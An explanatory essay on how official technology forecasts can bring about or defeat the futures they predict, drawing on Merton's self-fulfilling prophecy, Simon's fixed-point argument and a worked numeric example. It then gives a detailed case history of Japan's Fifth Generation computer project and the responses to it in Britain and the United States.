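# State technology foresight programs and their effect on the futures they forecast

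## How an official forecast can change what happens

Technology foresight is the organised study of how science and technology may develop over years or decades, meant to help people decide what to do now. Governments have practised it for more than fifty years. Japan began to survey its scientists and engineers in 1969 and has repeated the survey about every five years since. Germany and Britain set up national programs in the 1990s, and the chip industry set out its expectations in detailed technical timetables. In 2017 China published a plan to lead the world in artificial intelligence by 2030. These documents differ in form, but they all gave people with money to spend a picture of the future, and some of those people then spent it. When a ministry predicts a new kind of computer and one is built, it therefore has to ask whether the prediction helped to bring it about.

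### Forecasts, foresight, plans and roadmaps

A forecast is a statement that something will happen, usually with a date or a probability. Foresight is a wider exercise in which people explore several possible futures to inform decisions, and it may include forecasts. Japanese long had a single word, *yosoku*, for both. Cuhls (2016) explains in *Shaping the Future* that the official English translation became "foresight" only with the eighth Japanese survey, when the organisers added scenarios and other methods to what had begun as a Delphi survey alone (a questionnaire that experts answer in two or more rounds, seeing the group's earlier answers before each new round). The organisers also adopted the British science-policy scholar Ben Martin's definition of foresight as looking systematically into the longer-term future to identify the research areas and technologies likely to bring the greatest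 economic and social benefits. Foresight in this sense already involves choosing what to support, and Cuhls calls it "not planning, but a step on the way to planning".

A plan sets out what an organisation intends to do. A roadmap is a list of technical targets, agreed by many organisations, that shows which problems they must solve by when. The best-known roadmaps sustained Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of components on a chip. Lécuyer (2020), in *Driving Semiconductor Innovation*, argues that Gordon Moore and his associates established them to set the direction and pace of the whole industry's work. Real documents mix these types. A ministry's plan usually contains forecasts, and a company that reads a forecast from the body that awards research grants will reasonably take it as a hint about the grants.

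According to Cuhls, industry did most of Japan's research and development around 1970, and the government thought the country lacked a strategic vision for science and technology. It wanted its foresight survey to create a common view of priorities that would guide firms. The survey had no explicit role in public policy and affected research budgets only indirectly. The institute that later ran it also valued it for making scientists think about long-term trends at regular intervals and for bringing in a steady flow of knowledge from outside the government. The written questionnaire also let participants settle conflicts of judgment without confronting one another.

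Influence was therefore part of the purpose from the start, and Cuhls concludes that scoring such surveys by how many predictions come true is "nonsense." A government that changes its priorities and stops supporting a technology has used the survey well, she argues, yet the prediction about that technology then counts as a miss. Her objection seems right, but evaluators who don't score the predictions have to measure the survey's influence instead, because otherwise no result could show that a foresight program had failed.

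### Prophecies that make themselves true or false

*The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy*, by the American sociologist Robert Merton (1948), gives the best-known account of how a belief about the future can produce that future. It begins with a sentence by an older sociologist, W. I. Thomas: "If men define situations as real, they are real in their consequences." Merton illustrates this with an invented bank, the Last National Bank, which is flourishing in 1932 with a large part of its resources liquid. Then a false rumour spreads that it is insolvent. Depositors who believe it queue to withdraw their savings, the queues frighten other depositors, and within two days the bank has failed, making the rumour true. Merton contrasts this with Halley's comet, whose orbit is unaffected by predictions of its return.

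Another of his examples involves two governments that believe war between them is inevitable. Each answers the other's "offensive" moves with "defensive" ones, stocks of arms and raw materials grow, and the expectation of war eventually helps to create it. Neither government has to be foolish for this to happen, because each is responding to something the other has really done.

Merton also saw that such cases are hard to recognise afterwards, because the prophet will point to the course of events as proof of having been right all along. A ministry whose forecast came true can do the same, and we cannot tell from the success alone whether it foresaw the event or caused it. To find out whether a belief has made itself true, one can look for a place where people stopped acting on it, as Merton did. White trade unionists of his day justified keeping Black workers out of their unions by saying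 that Black workers broke strikes. Merton replied that the exclusion had caused the strikebreaking, since men shut out of unions and of most other jobs could hardly refuse an employer who offered them work. His evidence was that Black strikebreakers had almost disappeared from industries where the unions had let Black workers in.

Merton mentions the opposite case only in a footnote, where he calls it the "suicidal prophecy". A self-defeating forecast fails because people acted on it. If a health ministry warns of a shortage of doctors and the government opens new medical schools in time, the warning turns out wrong, as the ministry hoped.

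For technology, it is more useful to call a forecast self-fulfilling if it comes true, or comes closer to the truth, because someone published it and others acted on it. Merton reserved the term for beliefs that are false at the outset, which is too narrow here. A forecast that a machine will exist in ten years is often neither true nor false yet, because the date depends on what people do in the meantime.

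### Can a public forecast be right when people react to it?

In 1928, twenty years before Merton's essay, the economist Oskar Morgenstern had already argued that any economic forecast published with authority and reach will change economic activity, and with it the outcome the forecast was meant to predict. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023) recount his argument in *Performative Prediction*. A forecaster could try to allow for the reaction, but the corrected forecast would provoke another reaction and need another correction, and it is not obvious that the process ever ends.

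Two papers showed in 1954 that a public forecast can change the events it predicts. In *The Predictability of Social Events*, Grunberg and Modigliani (1954) distinguished private predictions, which the forecaster keeps secret and which therefore change nothing, from public ones. They asked when a public prediction could alter events and still come true. Their example was a market in which suppliers hear a price forecast, change their expectations and so change the price. Herbert Simon studied the same problem in election polls. Some voters join the side that a poll puts ahead (the bandwagon effect) and others rally to the side behind (the underdog effect), so publishing an accurate private estimate may make it wrong.

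Let the forecast be a number between 0 and 1, such as a candidate's share of the vote, and let *R*(*f*) be the result if the pollster publishes *f*. A public forecast is correct if *R*(*f*) = *f*. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner present Simon's proof that such a forecast exists as a puzzle about drawing a curve inside a square. The forecast runs along the bottom of the square and the result up the side, so the two are equal on the diagonal. The curve *R* starts on the left edge, on or above the diagonal, and ends on the right edge, on or below it. If the pencil stays inside the square and never leaves the paper, it must touch the diagonal, and the forecast at that point comes true after publication. The proof requires only that the result is bounded and that *R* is continuous, meaning that the curve has no jumps. Brouwer's fixed-point theorem extends the proof to forecasts of several quantities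 at once.

This refutes the claim that a correct public forecast is impossible in principle, but it helps the forecaster much less in practice. *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions* (Palacio-Vera, 2023) points out that the forecaster in Grunberg and Modigliani's model has to know the whole response function, including how far suppliers will believe the forecast. The correct forecast depends on that degree of belief, so the forecaster may never find it even if it exists. *On the predictability of economic events* (Jordan, 1980) shows that under uncertainty a statistically correct public prediction may not exist at all, even in an otherwise well-behaved economy, unless the forecaster bases it on a very narrow class of data. *Self-defeating predictions and the fixed-point theorem* (1982), published in *Inquiry*, attacks Simon's proof on philosophical grounds.

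In *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, Perdomo (2025) proves that a forecaster who can publish many predictions and observe the results can learn to make predictions that agree with outcomes on average, even when those predictions affect the outcomes. This agreement holds both overall and within whatever groups the forecaster chooses to check. The forecaster does not need to know beforehand how outcomes respond to predictions. The response can even change abruptly as the prediction changes, because the method can choose forecasts partly at random. This works for a hospital that predicts heart disease in thousands of patients, but it is much less useful to a ministry that gets one attempt at forecasting a given machine and may wait fifteen years for the result.

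### A worked example

Suppose a device needs three more years of work regardless of what people expect, plus half a year for every year they expect to wait, because firms that expect a long wait hire later and invest less. If people expect it in *f* years, it arrives in 3 + 0.5*f* years. Only an expectation of 6 years turns out to be correct, because 3 + 0.5 × 6 = 6.

Now suppose the government announces that the device will arrive in 4 years, and everyone believes it. The device arrives in 3 + 0.5 × 4 = 5 years, which is a year later than forecast but a year earlier than if everyone had expected 6. If the government had cared only about accuracy, it would have forecast 6 years and been exactly right, but the forecast would not have brought the device any sooner.

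The effect is weaker if firms average the ministry's forecast of four years with their own estimate of six. They then expect five years, and the device takes five and a half. The effect also shrinks if firms realize, before they commit any money, that the device will take five years if they expect four. They will then expect five, which would make it five and a half, and repeating this reasoning moves their estimate back towards six. An over-optimistic forecast therefore speeds up development only if firms act on it before they work this out.

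An optimistic forecast can also slow the work. Firms that hear a device is coming soon might relax, assuming that a rival or the state will supply it. The table compares the original rule with one in which expectations make no difference and one in which optimism slows the work.

| How expectations affect the date | Forecast of 4 years | Forecast of 6 years | Forecast of 8 years |
|---|---|---|---|
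| Optimism speeds the work: 3 + 0.5*f* | arrives in 5 | arrives in 6 | arrives in 7 |
| No effect: always 6 | arrives in 6 | arrives in 6 | arrives in 6 |
| Optimism slows the work: 9 − 0.5*f* | arrives in 7 | arrives in 6 | arrives in 5 |

A forecast of 6 is exactly right in every row, so we cannot tell from its accuracy alone which row describes the world, or whether a different forecast would have helped, done harm or had no effect.

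Which row applies depends on how people respond to one another. Palacio-Vera divides them into "trackers", who do what they expect others to do, like depositors in a bank run, and "hermits", who do the opposite, like drivers avoiding a traffic jam. Firms that must settle on a common technical standard are mostly trackers, while a firm looking for a field without competitors is a hermit. Palacio-Vera finds that in a group of only trackers, a fully believed public forecast can come true even where no correct private forecast was possible, and that the main obstacle is whether people believe the forecaster. Governments have an advantage because they can back a forecast with their own money.

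Accuracy can even hide a poor result. If research projects succeeded exactly as often as the official forecast predicted, a ministry that announced a 50% chance of success would see half of them succeed, and its forecasts would be well calibrated. Had it announced 100%, all of them would have succeeded and its forecasts would have been just as well calibrated. Real projects don't follow forecasts this closely, but Perdomo proves the general point that forecasts can pass every check of agreement with outcomes and still explain none of the variation in them. He suggests that forecasters reconsider what they want from a prediction, since they can also judge it by the outcomes it brings about.

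Hardt and Mendler-Dünner describe two ways to predict well. A forecaster can learn how the world is or steer it towards a state in which the forecast is right. For state programs, it makes sense to use "steering" more broadly, to mean any difference an official forecast makes to attention, money, work or outcomes. By that definition, the announcement of 4 years steered successfully even though it missed its date.

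### How promises become requirements

The equation assumes that firms work faster when they expect a device sooner. Sociologists of technology have tried to explain why they would. Their field, the sociology of expectations, owes much to Harro van Lente and Arie Rip, two Dutch scholars who studied what happens to a technological promise after people start repeating it. Van Lente's central claim in *Promising technology* (1993) is that promises turn into requirements. He traced this in a research project at the chemical company Akzo, the rise of membrane technology as a field, and the worldwide race for high-definition television. At Akzo, expectations shaped the research agenda and protected the project.

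In rough outline, the process begins when somebody says that a new technique could do something valuable. At first the promise is vague and nobody is committed to delivering it. If enough people repeat it, others begin to ask what it would take to keep it, and they break it down into specific functions that the technique must perform. Borup and Konrad (2004), in *Expectations in Nanotechnology and in Energy*, describe how these requirements mark out a "protected space", with funding and a research project, in which people can work without having to show a finished product. The results lead to new and more definite promises, and the cycle starts again. Over several rounds the gap between promise and technology may shrink, though Borup and Konrad add that it does not always.

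A widely shared promise about a technology puts pressure even on people who would rather stay out. A research director who ignores it has to explain why, and a firm that doubts it must still reckon with competitors who believe it. An agency that has told parliament a technology is coming will want to see progress by the next budget. These people can act on the promise without believing it, as long as they think others will hold them to it. This makes the mechanism stronger than the rumour about Merton's bank, which would have stopped working as soon as depositors no longer believed it.

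An official forecast can still fail. Borup and Konrad describe cycles of hype and disappointment, in which expectations grow and then lose their influence more or less suddenly. The early work gives little idea of how large any of these effects are. Case studies show how a promise got into a budget much better than they show what the budget would have been without it.

A further difficulty is that official foresight is only one of many sources of expectations. Van Lente (2012), in *Navigating foresight in a sea of expectations*, observes that formal and informal anticipations saturate technological development. They appear throughout company announcements, conference talks and magazine articles. A government survey adds to them, often drawing on the same experts who supplied the others. Borup and Konrad reported that researchers had hardly studied how foresight exercises deal with expectations,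 and that this was "just assumed to work out alright".

### Four links and two rival explanations

An official forecast normally changes a technology only if decision-makers take up the forecast, funding shifts, the work changes, and the outcome changes as a result. Each step needs separate evidence because one step may not lead to the next.

Take-up means that someone decided differently because of the forecast. A minister quoting it in a speech is weak evidence of this, since politicians also quote forecasts to justify decisions they have already made. A budget request that officials refused before publication and granted afterwards is much stronger evidence. For funding, it matters whether the money was new or a department had moved it from another budget heading. Funding is also the only link in the chain that is sometimes unnecessary, because a scientist may take up a fashionable problem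 without extra money.

The third link is easy to overrate because a laboratory can change the title of its grant application and carry on with the same experiments. Borup and Konrad note that "nanotechnology" served largely as an umbrella term for existing research in materials physics, chemistry and biochemistry. Evidence that the work changed would be new kinds of project, researchers who moved in from other fields, or lines of research that were dropped. The last link, the outcome, is the hardest to establish because it means comparing the technology that exists with what would have existed without the forecast, when firms and governments in other countries were also working on it. If the forecast was a warning, success means that the predicted event did not happen.

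One of the two other explanations to exclude at every link is that the forecasters only recorded what was already under way. This is a serious possibility whenever a survey questions the people doing the work, because they know what their laboratories have planned. In the worked example, suppose that before the ministry's announcement, firms already expected the device in 4 years. It then arrives in 5 years with or without the announcement. Researchers can check for this by finding out which budgets, teams and prototypes existed before the forecast appeared.

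The other explanation is that a common cause produced both the forecast and the spending. If a breakthrough cuts the unavoidable work from three years to two, the device now arrives in 2 + 0.5*f* years, and the self-confirming expectation falls from 6 years to 4. The ministry's experts hear of the breakthrough and forecast 4 years. Firms hear of it independently, also expect 4 years and increase their investment, and the device arrives in 4. The forecast was accurate, investment rose after it, and the device came two years earlier than anyone had once thought likely, but the forecast caused neither the investment nor the earlier arrival.

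A breakthrough, an oil shock or a foreign rival may prompt both a forecast and the spending that follows it. Because the spending comes after the forecast either way, detecting such a common cause requires a comparison like the one Merton made between industries, using a country or field that faced the same conditions but had no official forecast. If spending rose just as much there, the forecast probably added little. Where no such comparison exists, researchers can still check whether the money went to the technologies the forecasters named or equally to neighbouring ones they left out.

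## Japan's Fifth Generation computer project, 1979 to 1995

In 1981 a committee working for Japan's Ministry of International Trade and Industry (MITI) predicted that a "fifth generation" of computers, able to reason with stored knowledge, would be in wide use in the 1990s. MITI then spent about 54 billion yen over eleven years on research towards such machines. The engineers passed the lower end of their speed target, but there was no market for the machines. Because MITI ordered the prototypes itself, their existence is poor evidence that the forecast influenced anyone else. Evidence of wider influence has to come from what Japanese companies and researchers did, and from what became of logic programming.

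### The committee's picture of the 1990s

In the mid-1970s MITI asked the Japan Information Processing Development Center (JIPDEC), a non-profit organisation backed by government and industry, to investigate a computer that would break with all earlier designs. The main study began in 1979. *Fifth Generation Computer System (FGCS) summary* (Kahaner, 1993) reprints an account by Koichi Furukawa, who helped plan the project. The planners also considered better workstations and supercomputers for science. Choosing the targets took well over a hundred meetings and about as many committee members. JIPDEC also commissioned a study of how to draw up such a plan, *第5世代コンピュータの技術開発計画設定手法の実用化研究* (1980), with a subsidy from bicycle-racing proceeds.

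JIPDEC's *Preliminary Report on Study and Research on Fifth-Generation Computers 1979-1980* (1981) names the people involved. The chairman, Tohru Moto-oka, was a professor of electrical engineering at the University of Tokyo. Managers from Fujitsu, Hitachi, NEC, Toshiba, Mitsubishi Electric and Oki sat on the main committee with professors, government scientists and a manager from the Fuji Bank. The companies that would have to build the new computers therefore helped write the forecast, and they may have included some things they were already planning.

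The committee expected information systems to become "central tools in all areas of social activity". Factories were already efficient, so the committee looked to computers to raise productivity in farming, fishing, distribution, public services and offices, and to help care for an ageing population, in which 12% of people would be 65 or older by 1990. Users would talk to the machines, show them pictures and ask questions in everyday language. The committee listed 26 research themes, including machine translation and speech understanding, and planned to complete prototypes by 1990. It thought Japan no longer needed to chase more advanced countries and should set its own research goals.

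MITI presented the plan to foreign researchers at a conference in Tokyo in October 1981. The German computer scientist Wolfgang Bibel was one of the six invited lecturers. In his *Evaluation Report on the FGCS Project* (1992), he recalls talking in August 1979 with Kazuhiro Fuchi, a government scientist who chaired the subcommittee on basic theory. They found they shared a vision of logic as a uniform basis for building and using computers. Fuchi seems to have had the project's central idea before most of the hundred meetings took place.

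### Logic as the link between programs and machines

Manufacturers had designed their computers mainly for arithmetic. The committee wanted a machine that could hold a body of knowledge, such as a country's laws, and draw conclusions from it. It called this knowledge information processing. Such a machine required a language that people could use to write down knowledge and that the hardware could run directly.

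The planners chose logic programming, in which a program consists of facts and rules, as in the language Prolog. For example, a program might contain the facts that Aiko is Ben's parent and Ben is Chie's parent, and the rule that a parent's parent is a grandparent. If someone asks for a grandparent of Chie, the computer matches the question to the rule, then looks in the facts for Chie's parent, Ben, and for Ben's parent, Aiko. Each of these steps is one logical inference, so engineers could express a machine's speed in logical inferences per second (LIPS).

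Large problems need enormous numbers of these steps. A logic program states what is true and can leave open the order in which the computer checks it, so many processors can in principle work on different parts at once. The committee therefore proposed a prototype with about 1,000 processors that together would make between 100 million and 1 billion inferences a second. The best Prolog systems of the time made 40,000 inferences a second and large parallel machines hardly existed, according to *Evaluation of the FGCS Project* by David Warren, a Bristol University computer scientist who was one of several foreign experts to assess the project in 1992. Even the lower end of the target was 2,500 times faster than those systems.

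In *Report on the Success of Japan's Fifth Generation Project* (1992), Philip Treleaven of University College London defends the choice of logic by saying that there was no alternative at the time, since neural networks, which learn from examples, were "a good seven years away". This overstates the case, because the committee's own list of machines to study included dataflow designs, in which each operation runs as soon as its inputs arrive, and an improved version of the conventional computer.

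The committee gave a figure for the machines' speed but not for their intelligence. John McCarthy (1983), one of the founders of artificial intelligence, noticed this in *Review of Feigenbaum and McCorduck*, his review of an American book about the project. He called "knowledge information processing" a vague term that was "non-committal about specific performance". He expected the parallel machines to succeed because building them was straightforward engineering. He was much less hopeful that computers would process knowledge intelligently within ten years, since this required scientific discoveries that nobody could schedule. When he visited the project, he asked who was working on common sense, his own subject, and learned that no one was. His forecast turned out better than the committee's.

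### What the money built

In 1982 MITI and private companies founded the Institute for New Generation Computer Technology (ICOT) to run the project, with Fuchi as its scientific director. He began with about forty engineers and computer scientists, all under 35, on loan from the leading computer companies for three years at a time. *A Retrospective and Prospects of the Fifth Generation Computer Project* (Ishikawa 1993) puts the later staff at around 100 and the total cost at 54.15 billion yen, or about $417 million. MITI provided the research budget and had to negotiate it every year with the Ministry of Finance.

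| Stage | Fiscal years | Purpose | Budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial | 1982 to 1984 | basic technologies | about 8 billion yen |
| Intermediate | 1985 to 1988 | small and medium subsystems | about 22 billion yen |
| Final | 1989 to 1991 | complete prototype | about 21 billion yen |
| Added year | 1992 | evaluation and improvement | 3.6 billion yen |

The researchers first needed a computer for writing logic programs, so they built the Personal Sequential Inference machine (PSI), a single-user workstation that made inferences one at a time. *Overall Design of SIMPOS*, by Takagi, Yokoi and colleagues, describes it as the project's first major product. Its operating system, SIMPOS, was also a logic program, written in an extended form of Prolog called ESP. The processor of the first PSI took up more than ten circuit boards. The processor of its successor, PSI-II, needed three, and each processor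 of the later parallel machines fitted on one.

Moving to many processors exposed a problem with Prolog. A Prolog program looking for a road from one town to another tries one route and, if it reaches a dead end, goes back and tries the next. This backtracking is convenient for the programmer, but when several parts of a program run at the same time and exchange results, one part may already have acted on a choice that another then withdraws. Researchers in Britain and Israel had designed logic languages without backtracking, and Kazunori Ueda, an ICOT researcher, simplified their approach in Guarded Horn Clauses (GHC). Each GHC rule begins with a condition called the guard. Once a rule's guard is satisfied, the machine commits to that rule and drops the alternatives.

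GHC became the core of KL1, the language on which ICOT based all its later machines and programs. Furukawa considered it the most important achievement of the project, because one group could now build hardware to run KL1 while another wrote software in it. The software group tested its work on the Multi-PSI, an experimental parallel machine, and within about six months wrote the first version of an operating system, which had about 44,000 lines.

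The final machines were the Parallel Inference Machines (PIM), in five models. The project's official final evaluation, 電子計算機基礎技術開発推進委員会's *第五世代コンピュータ・プロジェクト 最終評価報告書* (1993), describes the programs that ran on them. One compared protein sequences and another played Go. A legal program used statutes and past judgments to suggest how the law might apply to a new case, and a theorem prover settled some open questions in algebra. The 1981 forecast had described a computer that could talk and see, but it never reached the prototype stage. The researchers found that a computer would need a vast store of organised background knowledge to treat sounds and pictures as anything more than numbers, so from the middle stage they concentrated on written language rather than speech and images.

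### The speeds against the target

The two fastest models performed almost equally well, although one had twice as many processors as the other.

| | Processors | Peak speed, million LIPS | Peak speed per processor, million LIPS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target | about 1,000 | 100 to 1,000 | 0.1 to 1 |
| PIM/p | 512 | 156 | 0.30 |
| PIM/m | 256 | 153 | 0.60 |

The official evaluators measured these results against 100 million LIPS and concluded that ICOT had far exceeded its target. But the machines reached less than a sixth of the upper end of the original range. ICOT also never built a single machine with 1,000 processors, and its five models had that many only in total. The individual processors were fast enough, though. A thousand PIM/m processors working together perfectly would have reached about 600 million LIPS.

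These are peak speeds, which real programs seldom reach, but the parallel design worked well in practice. The theorem prover ran more than 200 times faster on 256 processors than on one, and a program that simulated electronic circuits ran 166 times faster, even though its task did not divide easily. Warren adds that an inference in KL1 does somewhat less than one in Prolog, so a direct comparison with the 40,000 LIPS of 1981 overstates the new machines' gain. He still credits ICOT with a more than thousandfold improvement. He compares building a machine and its operating system entirely around a language like KL1 to climbing Everest, a heroic feat that might bring no immediate economic benefit.

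### Why the machines found no market

ICOT's special hardware competed with ordinary processors that became faster every year. Warren judged that by 1992 the best general-purpose chips ran logic programs at least as fast as the PSI workstations. He thought that parallel computers already on sale might come close to the PIM if someone moved ICOT's software onto them. Bibel, who judged the project an outstanding success, also observed that by the time a specialised machine was ready, general-purpose ones had improved enough to make up for their lack of specialisation. He remained convinced that dedicated logic machines would eventually win.

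The committee had foreseen the technical change that caused this trouble. In 1981 JIPDEC reported that within a few years a single chip would hold a processor on the scale of those in the big computers of the day, and that individuals would own machines of comparable power. It was right about this, but wrongly expected cheap circuits to undermine conventional computing and make room for "something similar to artificial brains". Cheap circuits also made conventional computers cheaper and faster, and people already had the software to run on them.

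MITI gave ICOT's software away, but according to Kahaner's summary, users needed one of the project's custom machines (a PSI, a Multi-PSI or a PIM) to run it. A version for Unix, the standard operating system of research computers, was good enough for learning KL1 but too slow for large programs. Warren's group wanted to collaborate, but British industry would have had to pay half the cost of any joint research. He thought British firms were unlikely to take an interest while the software ran only on custom machines.

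Logic programming would have been hard to sell even without this handicap. KL1 programmers had to specify which parts of a program could run in parallel, and they had to write their own search procedures because the language had none built in. Warren concluded that KL1 was too low-level for most users but too high-level to be the most efficient base for implementing other languages. His own group was developing a system that found the parallelism automatically, so he was not neutral. But he also pointed out that ICOT had done too little to compare its programs with the best conventional ones the same effort could have produced, and without such comparisons companies had no particular reason to switch.

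The wider market for knowledge processing was also disappointing. Japanese companies had begun to try expert systems, which apply rules taken from human specialists to one narrow field. But according to Kahaner's summary, a JIPDEC director reported doubts that these systems could spread much further with the development techniques available. The official evaluators conceded that many problems had to be solved before the project's basic technology could be turned into practical systems.

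Warren also blamed the plan itself. He argued that nobody can plan ten years of basic research in advance, and that ICOT's fixed schedule of phases, milestones and hardware deliveries was better suited to industrial development. ICOT's own *R&D History of the FGCS Project* instead describes researchers drawing up detailed plans for each stage only at the end of the previous one. Both descriptions fit part of the record. ICOT replaced Prolog as its core language, dropped speech and took up genetics and law, none of which a rigid plan would have allowed. But it kept building its own hardware for eleven years, even though that was the decision it most needed to reconsider.

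### A dispute about the purpose

Nakamura and Shibuya (1996), in *Japan's technology policy*, argue that the project's aim was to use public money for basic research that would benefit the international community. Critics usually fault the project for its lack of products, but Nakamura and Shibuya write that industrial competitiveness "was never the goal". They conclude that the project succeeded, judging it by its effect on academic research, by what other countries gained from it and by whether it overcame the usual reasons for companies to underinvest in such work.

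Documents from the time only partly support the project's defenders. According to Furukawa, officials were discussing a move away from catching up with foreign industry and towards risky research of worldwide value. ICOT published its results openly and welcomed foreign scientists from the start. But JIPDEC's 1981 report put meeting international competition and contributing to international cooperation under the same heading. It said the project would help the Japanese computer industry develop more creative technology and would give the country "a means of bargaining power". Competitiveness was therefore one of the project's goals, and the defenders' account leaves out that this goal was not achieved.

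Historians also disagree about the failure because they interpret the project's goals differently. In *The Next Generation Computer*, Donahue argues that American accounts treat the project as a puzzling failure because visitors from the United States looked for their own research goals in it and missed the Japanese ones. In his view, the Japanese vision tied artificial intelligence more closely to society and the economy. This may well explain why some visitors were unimpressed, but it is a weaker defense of the project's reputation, because a laboratory prototype falls especially far short of making computers part of daily life.

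The favourable reviews of 1992 should also be discounted somewhat, because Bibel had shared Fuchi's vision since 1979, Warren's field had received what he called "a tremendous boost", and both recommended that ICOT's work continue. In his most useful test, Warren compared ICOT with similar research institutes in Europe and America and found its achievements on a par with theirs. That is a respectable result, but far from the transformation the committee had predicted.

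### What the plan changed inside Japan

MITI acted on the forecast, but it would probably have paid for some large computer project in the 1980s even without the committee. The ministry had wanted a radically new computer since the mid-1970s, had already sponsored a research association for advanced chips, and started another ten-year computing program as soon as this one ended. The planners influenced what kind of project it funded, in particular by choosing logic programming over the other possibilities on their list.

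Companies had easy access to the plan because their own managers had helped to write it. Treleaven regards the plan as one of the project's main achievements and says it gave him the feeling of holding a "Road Map". He describes committees and conferences gathering information from around the world and passing it quickly to Japanese firms. It is harder to establish whether those firms then changed their research. The official evaluators recall that private companies put great effort into machine translation at the beginning because they expected practical knowledge processing fairly soon. The plan may have encouraged them, since translation was the first theme on the committee's list. But the evaluators attribute the effort to the optimism of the period, which may equally have inspired both the companies and the committee. To separate the plan's influence from that optimism, one would need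 to know what the same laboratories were spending on translation before 1981.

The plan's effect on researchers' training is much better documented. Japanese engineers seldom changed employers, so what one company's laboratory learned did not easily reach another. Odagiri, Nakamura and Shibuya (1997), in *Research Consortia as a Vehicle for Basic Research*, find that a temporary institute with borrowed staff overcame this problem effectively. Combining the companies' different strengths mattered less than it had in the earlier chip association, and the project contributed most by spreading the knowledge it created. Without ICOT, most of these young engineers would presumably have spent those years on their employers' work. They also got to know researchers abroad. Gilles Kahn of the French national institute INRIA remarked that Europeans had previously seen Japan's technology but not the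 faces of its researchers.

The arrangement had drawbacks. Warren understood that ICOT could not choose most of its staff, and it lost them after three years, just as they had become experienced. Odagiri and his co-authors doubt that the project can serve as a model for later ones. Broader evidence gives more support to the decision to do basic research. Sakakibara's *When Do Research Consortia Work Well and Why?* examines a large number of Japanese government consortia, using the patents that member firms obtained before, during and after taking part. The consortia appear to have worked best when they focused on basic research. That is an average over many projects, so it does not show whether this one repaid its 54 billion yen.

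Logic programming gained the most from the forecast. Furukawa says that nobody had attempted systematic research based on Prolog before the project, and the committee's choice brought the field money, machines and a generation of young engineers. Dataflow machines and improved conventional computers are useful comparisons because they were also on the 1981 list but did not become the basis of the project. Logic programming was also advancing abroad, since Ueda developed GHC from foreign languages, but probably no one else would have built five parallel computers for it.

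The forecast did much less to change the computers people used in the 1990s. The official evaluators pointed out that parallel computing had seemed a dream in 1982 and that parallel machines were reaching the market by 1993. The committee had foreseen this correctly, but the machines on sale did not depend on ICOT's language or hardware. Warren thought the spread of parallel computers was technologically inevitable, so this part of the forecast would very probably have come true even if nobody had published it.

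From 1993 to 1995 a smaller follow-on project rewrote KL1 and its operating system for ordinary Unix machines, as Warren and Bibel had urged. The PIM/p and PIM/m are now in the National Science Museum in Tokyo, according to the IPSJ Computer Museum's *Start of the 5th Generation Computer Project for Knowledge-Based Information Processing*. MITI had already moved on to its next venture, the Real World Computing program. The program's founding committee met on 19 and 20 May 1992, less than two weeks before the Fifth Generation's closing conference opened, as the Korean analyst Hwang (황, 1992) reports in *제 5세대 컴퓨터 硏究의 功過*. Treleaven read the new program's documents and thought that replacing "logic" with "neural networks" in the Fifth Generation plan would produce almost the same text. He meant this as praise for the earlier plan. It also suggests that the ministry's picture of future computing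 had never depended much on logic, and that logic programming could lose its official support as quickly as it had gained it.

In *Effectiveness of Japan's government sponsored research project*, Nakamura (2002) finds that the new program's papers compared favourably with the Fifth Generation's in citations over the first six years. The participating companies also seem to have taken out more patents because they joined.

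## How Britain, Europe and American firms answered the Japanese plan

Between 1982 and 1984, Britain, the European Community and a group of American companies each started a large program of joint computing research. Many people at the time described these programs as answers to the Fifth Generation plan. If they were right, a Japanese committee's forecast led to several times more spending abroad than MITI spent on it at home. The dates support that account for Britain, where the plan helped researchers reverse a cut in their funding, but not for the European program, which officials in Brussels were already preparing in 1980.

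### What the British delegation brought home

In September 1981 MITI invited Britain's Department of Industry to send observers to the Tokyo conference. Keliher (1987), in *Policy-Making in Information Technology*, lists a team of six, led by the civil servant Reay Atkinson and including three professors of computing. They joined observers from fourteen other countries.

The team also had a commercial aim, because Kenneth Baker, the minister for information technology, hoped to save the British industry through joint ventures with Japanese firms. *The Bureaucratic Imperative* (Ringrose, 1994) recounts that MITI's officials had no interest in British companies and wanted British academics instead. Donald Michie, a leading British researcher in artificial intelligence, reportedly said that this would be like "cooperating with a vacuum cleaner" (Ray, 1993, *Government-Sponsored Collaborative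 Research to Promote Information Technology*). Atkinson recalled that the team came home "deeply shaken" and convinced that Britain needed a program of its own.

The Fifth Generation project had not yet begun, so the visitors were reacting largely to Japan's intentions. In *Perspectives on Fifth Generation Computing*, a contemporary account, Gaines describes the announcement as a shock, partly because it gave artificial intelligence a status that the field did not yet have in the West. He adds that Japan's success in cars and semiconductors made its plans credible, and that this credibility helped Western researchers justify their own related work.

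### Feigenbaum's warning to America

Edward Feigenbaum, a Stanford computer scientist and pioneer of expert systems, gave an invited keynote at the Tokyo conference, where he praised the project and called for more international collaboration. Garvey (2018), in *Broken Promises & Empty Threats*, reports that as soon as Feigenbaum got home, he began touring American computer science departments at his own expense to warn them about the project. In 1983 he and the science writer Pamela McCorduck published *The Fifth Generation: Artificial Intelligence and Japan's Computer Challenge to the World*.

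They argued that knowledge was becoming more important to national wealth than material resources. In their view, Japan had few natural resources and so had to dominate the computer industry and build a new industry around knowledge. They thought success would make Japan the world's leading industrial power, and the United States might then become "the first great postindustrial agrarian society". To prevent this, they wanted an American project on the scale of the moon landing. COMPUTE! (1983), a magazine for home computer users, described the book as "more a call to arms" than a scare story. Lehmann-Haupt (1983), reviewing it for the New York Times News Service, wrote that it pointed "with a trembling finger" at Japan's commitment.

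Garvey sees the campaign as a way for American researchers to raise money by warning that Japan was about to build intelligent machines. They could no longer raise it by promising to build such machines themselves, because they had promised too much in the 1960s and their main sponsor, the Pentagon's research agency, had cut their funding in the early 1970s. Garvey's account of Feigenbaum's motives is partly inference, but Feigenbaum did stand to gain, because he had co-founded two companies that sold artificial intelligence software.

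Joseph Weizenbaum of MIT, who had written the early conversation program ELIZA, attacked the book in The New York Review of Books in October 1983. He pointed out that Herbert Simon and Allen Newell had made similar claims in 1958, when they wrote that machines could already think, learn and create, and would soon handle the whole range of problems open to the human mind. Weizenbaum thought the Japanese were very unlikely to build computers that understood or judged in the ordinary sense of those words. He expected them to build remarkable hardware, but nothing radically ahead of American designs, and this forecast held up well.

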